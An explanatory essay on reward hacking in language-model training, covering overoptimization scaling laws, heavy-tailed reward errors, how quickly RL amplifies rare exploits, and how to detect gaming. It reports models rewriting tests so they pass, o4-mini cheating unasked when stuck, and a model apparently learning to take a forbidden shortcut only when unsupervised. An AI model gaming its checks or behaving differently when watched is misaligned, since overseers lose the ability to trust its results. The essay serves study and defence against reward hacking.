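A team choosing between a few finished models is in this finite case and can check every pair, but a team training a neural network can't, because the network's parameters vary continuously. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee for a set of just two policies, the trained one and the reference model. This guarantee is much weaker than general unhackability, but it rules out the case where training raises the proxy reward and leaves the system worse than it was at the start.

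*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the definition to simulators. A simulator is exploitable if one policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality. The conditions that guarantee an interesting unhackable reward for a finite list of policies don't guarantee the equivalent for simulators, so shortening the list gives less protection with simulators than with rewards.

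Skalse and colleagues say the definition is arguably too strict. It counts a dishwashing robot's reward as hackable if the robot could solve climate change and earn nothing for it, although training the robot to wash dishes would never lead it to do this. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should set a threshold, so that reward hacking occurs only when the true reward falls below it. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect a gap between any practical reward and the intention behind it. We can't use it to predict whether a system will find the gap during training or how much damage that would do.

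### How true reward falls as optimisation continues

In early experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote deliberately imperfect rewards for several environments and checked whether optimising them led to reward hacking. According to Skalse and colleagues, it did in five of nine settings. In some of them, true reward dropped abruptly as the agents became more capable, while the proxy reward kept rising. The absence of reward hacking in a weaker agent is therefore poor evidence that a reward is safe for a stronger one.

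Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline for language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

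They optimised either with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its KL divergence from the original model is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

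Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each curve has its own α and β, and both curves rise at first and later fall. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples). For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.8, when d ≈ 4.5 (a KL of about 20). At four times that KL, the score has dropped to 1.1, and at a KL of about 148 the whole gain is gone.

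The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 in the reinforcement learning example doubles the KL at the peak to about 41, but raises the peak score only from 1.8 to 2.2. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model got larger, while α for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fitted. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

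A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. They also found that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for a similar gain.

Gao and colleagues' results on capability seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and they say neither model was capable enough to manipulate the grader deliberately. They caution that their curves may not hold for systems that are. The gold model is also a proxy for human intent, so the experiments leave out any error in human judgements.

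### What later work confirmed and revised

Overoptimization also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for response length didn't remove the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

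Gao and colleagues found that more preference data gave better gold scores, but they couldn't find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the training data contains M comparisons. They prove that no method can gain more than

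σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

over the original model, where K is the KL budget and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, extra optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Doubling the budget that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

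To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(log M) for the same proxy when the labels were noisy. The experiments establish that returns to data diminish sharply, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a mathematical approximation of KL-penalised training, so they have not yet tested policies trained with reinforcement learning.

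### Heavy-tailed reward errors

None of this explains why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for lucky noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward, and the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

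In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied errors that can be extreme. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Kwa et al. proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with both arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model.

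Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model but occasionally produces a response with an enormous score. Suppose the original model's responses score above x with probability 1/x³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average, at a KL of about 0.15. Raising the probability of scores above 100,000 to one in ten thousand also adds at least 10, but the KL is only about 0.0024. If the probability is e^(−x) instead, each change requires a KL of about 10, and aiming for rarer responses does not reduce it.

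If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward, true quality stays where it was, because nearly all the responses are unchanged. A KL penalty can't prevent this. But Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

They then examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by only about 0.02, a very small gain for so much divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out others that exploit the reward model more effectively. Even when policies that exploit a heavy tail exist, training may not find them.

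If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed errors can't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because the errors depended on quality, and they give an example. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from average, and adds normal noise with variance 4 to the rest. The errors are light-tailed and average out to zero at every level of quality. Yet the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so extreme selection on the proxy yields average quality.

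Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study dependence between the goal and the error more generally. If both are normally distributed, with variances a and b and covariance c, each extra point of a high proxy score comes with about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of the goal. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which keeps this ratio positive. Without that assumption, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the ratio is −0.25, so selecting for a higher proxy score lowers the goal even though neither the goal nor the error is heavy-tailed. They also construct a heavy-tailed error that drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises earlier results as a progression in which optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful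 as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. This progression is a reasonable first guess only if large errors don't tend to accompany poor responses.

Designers can limit extreme rewards in other ways. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of very rare, very high-scoring outputs. It proves that a fixed limit on this divergence prevents unbounded reward inflation for a broad class of tails. Bounding the reward also works, though Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping a stock-trading system's profits would remove its incentive to avoid very large losses. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 has no tail, but a system may still learn to earn a 1 every time without doing the task.

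### Is a better reward enough?

It would be simpler to put all this effort into improving the reward, and there are good reasons to do so. Larger reward models delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and two extra conditions would have stopped the arm from flipping its block. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, consider the reward and the objective nearly identical in ordinary mathematics training, where the grader compares the final answer with a known one.

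But most tasks have no answer key. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that a reward remains hackable if its ranking of policies differs at all from that of the intended reward, and the formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the amount of preference data needed grows quickly as the reward becomes more accurate. Even with a correct reward, agents can learn the wrong goal, as Shah and colleagues demonstrated. A team that has improved its reward also needs an independent way to check whether the improvement worked. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment.

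### A review before training

A review can start with a list of every behaviour that would earn a high reward, honest or not. The survey by Wang and colleagues sorts exploits by what they act on, which makes a useful checklist:

- Surface features of the output, such as length, formatting or agreement with the user.
- The reasoning, where a guess with an invented justification earns as much as a real derivation.
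- The evaluator, such as an AI judge with known biases.
- The environment, including test files, logs and cameras.

The reviewer should estimate how much reward each entry would earn and how hard it is compared with doing the task properly. In the red-block task, flipping the block would have been near the top of the list. Throwing it in the air might have been on the list too, since the reward counted height whenever the arm wasn't touching the block.

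The team also needs a second check that is kept out of training. Countdown-Code, a test environment built by Khalifa and colleagues, is a good example. The system must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. It receives two files and can edit both. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test.

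The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem, whatever the files now contain. Khalifa and colleagues withheld the true reward from training and counted an attempt as reward hacking if it earned the proxy reward but not the true one. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the possibilities include these:

| What the system submits | Proxy reward | True reward |
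|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 + 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 + 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 + 5 + 7, with the target changed to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| No expression, with the test rewritten to pass always | 1 | 0 |
| 3 × 7 + 5, with the test rewritten to pass always | 1 | 1 |

Khalifa and colleagues chose this design because ordinary mathematics training offers no loophole, while in realistic software tasks the true reward takes a lot of computation and involves judgement. Countdown-Code has an exact true reward that takes little computation, and a loophole that developers have also reported in real training systems. The next section covers how quickly models learn to use it.

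The last row of the table shows a weakness in the definition. A system that solves the problem and also rewrites the test doesn't count as hacking, although an auditor would want to know about the rewritten test. Recording which files the system changes would catch it.

Few teams can compute the true reward exactly, so the second check is usually a sample of human reviews, a hidden set of tests or a different measurement, such as a second camera angle. It should not share the grader's weaknesses, and the system should not be able to alter it. If the team repeatedly uses this check to choose between training runs, it gradually becomes another target, so keeping part of it in reserve helps.

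The reviewer should then try to cheat at the task and submit the results to both checks. If the checks rank two attempts in opposite orders and the second check is right about that pair, the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, and the reviewer has found a specific flaw to fix. Another model can help. When Khalifa and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to write example solutions, it sometimes rewrote the test when it couldn't find an answer, though no one had asked it to cheat.

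For language models, best-of-n sampling extends this search with little extra compute. The team samples many responses from the untrained model, picks the one with the highest proxy score among n of them as n increases, and grades each pick with the second check. If the second score peaks and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising, the reward has a problem that training is likely to make worse. If a few responses have extreme proxy scores, those are the ones to read first. Finding no problem is weaker evidence about the reward, because best-of-n only selects among responses the original model produces, and reinforcement learning can move much further from that model.

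## Estimating when a loophole will be found and amplified

A team can't tell from a list of loopholes whether a system will exploit them in a particular training run. The system first has to try a loophole at least once, and the updates then have to make it common. The mathematics of both steps is fairly simple, and several groups have measured how long they take in language models.

### The chance of a first find

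If a behaviour has probability p in each rollout, the probability that it appears at least once in N independent rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.16% and N = 128, the chance that a batch contains at least one example is about 19%. Over ten batches it rises to 87%, and 100 batches would contain about 20 examples on average even if training never reinforced one. A behaviour is likely to stay absent from a run only if it is rare compared with the total number of rollouts. For example, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million has only about a 1.3% chance of appearing in the same 12,800 rollouts.

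Trainers can estimate p by sampling from the starting model, but a sample with no gaming can miss behaviour that could appear many times in training. If none of n responses contains gaming, p could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A thousand clean responses are thus compatible with p = 0.3%, and a run with 100 steps of 256 rollouts could then include about 77 examples. A team would need to read about 1,900 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with p = 0.16% at least once.

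The formula also treats p as fixed, although updates that reinforce other behaviour can raise or lower it before the system first tries the loophole. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) also raises the possibility that a sufficiently capable model might influence its own exploration and so the outcome of its training.

### How fast the updates amplify it

Suppose the system either games the grader, which earns a reward of 1, or makes an honest attempt, which earns 0. Let p be the probability of gaming. A softmax policy gives each behaviour a score and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of that score, so the score for gaming minus the score for an honest attempt is the log-odds of gaming, log(p / (1 − p)).

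*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gives the gradient for each score as the behaviour's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. The average reward here is p, so the gradient is p(1 − p) for gaming and −p(1 − p) for the honest attempt. A step of size η therefore raises the log-odds of gaming by 2ηp(1 − p).

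The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01 when p is 1% and peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. So gaming grows slowly at first, speeds up as it becomes common, and slows down again once nearly every rollout includes it.

GRPO, in its usual form, also divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the log-odds now grow in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), which falls much less steeply as p shrinks. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this division changes the objective being maximised from p to the arcsine of √p.

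Davis and Recht also analyse a form of rejection sampling that generates responses until it has a fixed number of successes and trains only on those. This maximises log p. All three objectives are highest at p = 1, so the choice of objective affects how quickly a sufficiently flexible policy reaches that point, but not its final behaviour. Integrating the three growth rates shows how long a low starting rate delays the rise in p under each objective.

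| Treatment of rewards | Log-odds grow in proportion to | Steps to reach 50% from p = 0.1%, compared with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | p(1 − p) | 9.4 times as many |
| Rewards divided by their spread | √(p(1 − p)) | 3.2 times as many |
| Rejection sampling | 1 − p | 1.4 times as many |

These figures assume exact gradients. They also measure steps rather than rollouts, which makes rejection sampling look more efficient than it is, because it has to generate many responses per step when successes are rare.

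### Group size and honest successes

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes out the normalised advantage, the weight GRPO gives each response. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With one success among 16 rollouts, the success gets √15, or about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. GRPO gives this large weight to any rare success, including one the system earned by gaming the specification.

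The square-root rule assumes groups large enough to reflect p accurately. If gaming is so rare that most groups contain no example, a group of N rollouts has a chance of roughly Np of containing one. That example gets an advantage of √(N − 1), which is divided by N when the update averages over the rollouts. The expected push per group is therefore about p√(N − 1). So very rare gaming grows in proportion to p, as it does with raw rewards, and the square-root rule applies only later. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt roughly doubles the push at each step, from 3.9p to 7.9p.

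Honest successes shrink the advantage of a gamed one. If a group of 16 rollouts contains one gamed success and seven honest ones, each success gets an advantage of 1. With 14 honest successes alongside the gamed one, each gets about 0.26. If all 16 rollouts succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Success by honest attempts can slow the growth of gaming. If honest attempts succeed with probability q and gaming always succeeds, the growth rate with raw rewards becomes 2ηp(1 − p)(1 − q). Gaming grows ten times more slowly at q = 90% than at q = 0, but it still grows because it succeeds more often than honest attempts. If the system is learning to do the task properly, q rises during training, so the result depends on whether gaming becomes common before q gets close to 1.

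A weak KL penalty doesn't change this much. Mroueh shows that if each round of GRPO finds the exact optimum of its KL-penalised objective, the probability of success follows

log-odds(pₙ) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁)))

apart from a small smoothing constant. Here p_ref is the reference model's success rate and pₙ is the rate after round n. The last term is at least 2/β. With β = 0.01, it adds at least 200 to the log-odds, which takes a success rate of 1% to practically 100%. With β = 5, the rate settles at about 3%, still three times where it began. Mroueh has correct answers in mind, but the result applies to anything the grader accepts. Real training takes small steps and stops early, so the formula gives the direction of travel and not the speed.

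### Planted words in a small model

The clearest measurements of how starting frequency affects speed come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company sells training services and published the post alongside an offer of free computing credits. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward combined a visible task score with a hidden bonus for using a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned.

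In one set of runs, the task was to write a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The table shows how many steps it took for half the responses to contain the rewarded word, alongside the predictions of the two growth rules for policy gradients. Both predictions use the "midnight" run as the reference, so they match its result by construction.

| Word | Starting frequency | Steps to 50% | Square-root rule | Raw-reward rule |
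|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 33 | 56 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 41 | 83 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 | 58 | 165 |

A sixth word, "whisper", started at 84%, already above the threshold. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended. The three rarest words fall between the two predictions, as expected if many groups contained no example early on. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flatter below 1%. That fits "ocean" and "copper", which take almost the same time, but "Tuesday" starts at half the frequency of "copper" and takes more than twice as long.

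The starting frequencies are uncertain. All six are whole multiples of 1/640 after rounding, which suggests that Prime Intellect measured them on about 640 responses. If so, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single response, and its true frequency could plausibly be from 0.004% to 0.9%.

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe and that rarity only delays a hack. But the experiment tested no rates below 0.16%, and much rarer behaviour may never appear in a run of this length.

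Rewarding a word also changed the rest of the stories, making whatever tends to accompany that word more common. When the target was "Tuesday", nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked changed in frequency by more than 5 percentage points, and "iron" rose by 20 points. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such change, presumably because a copper key fits easily into a forest story.

### Difficulty and instructions

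In other experiments, Prime Intellect kept the hidden word the same ("silver") and varied how it scored the visible task, which was to write a short text that met conditions such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. When the visible score required every condition at once, it stayed near zero, and "silver" reached 50% in 38 steps. When only the easiest condition counted, the visible score was at its maximum from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps. When the visible score was an average over several conditions, the model could improve it gradually, and "silver" took 58 steps with all the conditions included and 77 with seven of them.

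Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two parts of the reward. If the visible score is the same for every response, only the hidden word creates differences in reward for training to learn from.

Dividing by the spread makes this effect stronger. Suppose the word contributes 1% of the reward and appears in one response out of 16. If all the visible scores are equal, that response gets the full advantage of 3.9, because dividing by the spread cancels the small weight. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the word adds about 0.09 to the response's advantage. A flaw that barely changes the reward can therefore dominate training on prompts where every response otherwise scores the same.

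A new condition can have the same effect as a task that is too hard. When Prime Intellect banned the letter "v", the model used the word "silver" more, even though it contains that letter. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the ban limited how far the visible score could rise.

Instructions gave less consistent results. The hidden word took off at step 64 with no extra instruction, at step 41 with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 with permission to optimise for any scoring pattern. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the word again took off earliest under the ban, at step 53, compared with step 66 with no instruction. With permission, that model didn't adopt the word within 100 steps.

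Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes the models more likely to produce "silver", whatever they are told about metals. That seems plausible for models this small, and the results from both sizes support it. The effect of permission changed direction between the two models, so it may be due to chance. Prime Intellect gives a single figure for each condition, and repeated runs of the same training can differ a lot.

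### Predicting onset from smaller runs

The best data on that variation come from *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), which reports 325 training runs covering 33 combinations of model and settings, which it calls recipes. The runs trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from LeetCode, a practice website. *SimHack* defines hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

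Most of the runs used the same loophole. The prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the model's code but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own. Passing that function earned the same reward as passing the real tests. Deng and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack if it supplied a worthless test function, even when its solution was correct. The definition in Countdown-Code misses hacks that come with a correct solution.

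When Deng and colleagues compared different starting policies and recipes, the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. One policy hacked more often than another before training but took longer to reach the threshold. A higher starting rate leads to earlier onset if everything else is equal, as in Prime Intellect's table, where only the word changed. When other things differ, the learning rate, the honest success rate and the order of the prompts can outweigh the starting rate.

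A second loophole shows that the total rate can also mislead. The model could pass by satisfying only the examples printed in the problem. Many early rollouts passed only the examples because of ordinary mistakes in otherwise genuine code, and far fewer hardcoded the expected answers, but hardcoding eventually dominated. Estimates of p should therefore count each kind of exploit separately.

Hacking tended to start earlier with more rollouts per prompt, as the group-size calculation implies. But Deng and colleagues measure onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many rollouts as a step with 16. While hacks are very rare, the calculation suggests that the larger group only halves the number of steps to onset, so it may still delay onset when measured in total rollouts.

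Lowering the learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ seems to have delayed the onset of hacking beyond the end of training. Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches the threshold. Both of their prediction methods have an error of exactly zero for the recipe with the lower rate, which suggests that its runs never reached the threshold. The result doesn't show whether the lower rate slowed hacking specifically or all learning.

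The order of the prompts also affected onset, which came earlier when training started with the easiest problems than with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left until late in training, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Orders they chose with a simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders, so changing the order might work as a countermeasure.

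The simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome for each prompt. It learns from real runs how much a success on one prompt changes these probabilities on all the others. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting the median of five real runs of the larger model from five other real runs gave an average error of 23.5%, which shows how much onset varies when only the random seed changes. Without the recipe that had zero error, the figures are about 13% and 27%.

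The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less compute than three runs of the larger model. But the method only works for a loophole that is already known and that a detector can recognise, and the new run must draw on the same pool of prompts.

### What earlier training contributes

The stage before reinforcement learning can determine whether there is a hack to amplify. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight openly available models directly on Countdown-Code, only two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

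Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues then finetuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, and about 1.2% of these passed by cheating. The finetuned models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the hacking in that model. It also shows that a model can have a near-zero hacking rate before a run and still be at serious risk of learning to hack during it.

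Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly hacked at all after the same finetuning, and Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20%. Khalifa and colleagues also ran a test with 2,000 finetuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Higher proportions led to earlier hacking in all three small models they tested. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% at every proportion, even at 5%, which meant only 100 cheating examples compared with nearly 190 in the larger dataset. The proportion of cheats seems to matter more than their number, though the two datasets also differ in how many honest examples they contain.

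The examples also influenced which loophole the model used. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen examples of cheating, almost always rewrote the test so that it would pass. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to match an expression it could find. Removing the sampling noise after training made Qwen2.5-7B hack more consistently: it hacked in 85% of attempts at a temperature of 1 and in 96% when it always chose the most likely token.

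EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning does not always produce hacking. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints from which a model could in principle work out each one. It tried many forms of training on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the measure of hacking rose about a fifth as fast as the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained errors but passed weak tests.

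Qwen3 models hacked readily in Deng and colleagues' runs, so the model family can't be the whole explanation. The number of loopholes probably matters too. Each problem set in those runs had a single loophole, so a success on one problem taught the model something useful for the rest. With 26 kinds of exploit, a success helps elsewhere only if the model generalises from one kind to another.

EleutherAI's experiments fit this explanation. EleutherAI finetuned models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3 did so in fewer than 5%, so Qwen3 could find new exploits but rarely tried to unless asked. The rate under ordinary prompts is the relevant one for estimating p, and a test that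 asks the model to cheat gives something closer to an upper limit.

### When an early find locks in

So far the honest behaviour has never earned more reward than the hack. If it does earn more, further training should correct an early hack, but sampling luck can prevent this.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) show how a policy can get stuck on the worse of two actions, where one earns 1 and the other earns 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps after choosing an unlikely action, and subtracted a baseline of −1 from every reward. The worse action then counts as 0 − (−1) = +1, so choosing it makes it more likely. Bad luck early on can make the policy choose the worse action almost every time, leaving little chance that it will try the better one. This happened in 5% of 100 runs with the smallest of three step sizes, and in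 14% and 22% with the two larger ones.

Whether a learner can get stuck permanently depends on how quickly it stops trying alternatives, which Mei and colleagues call the committal rate. Suppose it keeps choosing the same action, and its chance of trying something else at step t is 1/t². From step 2 onwards, the probability that it never tries anything else is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which converges to one half. If the chance falls only as 1/t, the product converges to zero, so the learner will eventually try something else. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm without outside information about which action is best cannot both approach the best policy faster than a rate of 1/t and be certain to reach it. Ordinary policy gradient with a softmax policy converges to the best action in probability, while natural policy gradient and a version that normalises the gradient's length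 can each get stuck permanently on any action. These proofs assume rewards without noise.

A good baseline makes the learner less likely to settle on an exploit. Chung and colleagues also tried three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, with starting probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The middle action is like an imperfect exploit that the learner finds long before the best solution. Some runs settled on it when the baseline was the one that minimises the variance of the updates, but none of the 15 runs did when the baseline was the policy's average reward. As the middle action becomes common, the average approaches 0.7, so that action gets almost no further reinforcement. A rare sample of the best action still counts as 0.3 above average. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that such a baseline can guarantee that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy.

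GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the worst of these results shouldn't apply to it directly. But guarantees of eventual convergence are of little use in a run of a few hundred steps. If every rollout in a group uses the same exploit and earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing moves the policy away from the exploit.

### Does more exploration help?

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned Leike and colleagues' gridworlds into text and used them to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO with groups of four samples. A strategy with a 1% probability has only about a 4% chance of appearing in each group. They argue that the models are competent enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, and then settle on it before trying anything safer.

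A clear case of lock-in comes from a task with a correct reward. The agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode and avoids the penalty of 1 point per step for wandering, even though reaching the goal would have earned far more. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but this result did not hold across random seeds.

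Lock-in is a weaker explanation for the boat race results. The trained models moved back and forth over one arrow and earned about 22 points. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, sailed proper laps without any training on the task and earned about 24. Because the two strategies earn nearly the same specified reward, better exploration would have created little incentive to switch.

In another gridworld, taking a shortcut loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, though the designers want the agent to always avoid it. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters reached about 25 points on the specified reward and 10 on the designers' measure. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. The gap is about 15 points at both sizes, although Çağatan and Zhao treat the larger model's result as the same failure with a narrower gap. A specified reward of 40 is close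 to the maximum, which suggests that the larger model had learned to avoid the shortcut when supervised and take it otherwise. The specified reward favors this behavior, and more exploration would only help the system find it sooner.

None of the standard remedies that Çağatan and Zhao tried solved the problem. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas made its behaviour more varied at first, but the model adopted the shortcut as soon as it came across it. Neither showing the model more of its recent moves nor giving credit to individual steps made a difference. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 had no effect on gaming, while a weight of 0.1 made the model's output incoherent. They point out that such a bonus varies the choice of individual tokens, whereas finding a different route requires the model to stick with an unusual plan for many moves.

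## Recognising gaming while training is under way

Training reward can't reveal gaming, because it rises whether the system is learning the task or exploiting the grader. The spread of the rewards doesn't help much either, because it peaks when about half the rollouts succeed, whether or not the system is gaming the grader. Someone watching a run needs measurements that don't depend on the grader, and needs to know how each one can fail.

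### The gap between training reward and a held-out check

Researchers usually start by comparing the training score with a score on problems kept out of training. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (*Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, 2026) did this while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 8,500 mathematics problems. They ran each evaluation twice, once with the model on a single GPU and once with its calculations split across two.

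| Step | Training accuracy | Evaluation, one GPU | Evaluation, two GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| 80 | 76.1% | 76.0% | 74.8% |
| 200 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 75.8% |
| 240 | 76.7% | 58.4% | 66.2% |

Zhou and colleagues call the drop in evaluation score at step 240, from about 75% to 58.4%, a classic signature of reward hacking. The drop is too large to be sampling error, since the scores are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests a test of 500 problems and a standard error of about 2 points. But overfitting to the training problems or a difference between training and evaluation conditions could also cause a drop like this.

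The evidence for gaming is weak. The reward depends on whether the final answer is right, which leaves little to exploit. Zhou and colleagues also infer gaming from the gap itself, not from rollouts that exploited the grader. Overfitting is more plausible, since the model had been through the training problems about 15 times. But memorising them should have kept training accuracy high, and it fell by nearly 3 points between steps 200 and 240. Overfitting also doesn't explain why the same model scored 7.8 points higher on two GPUs than on one.

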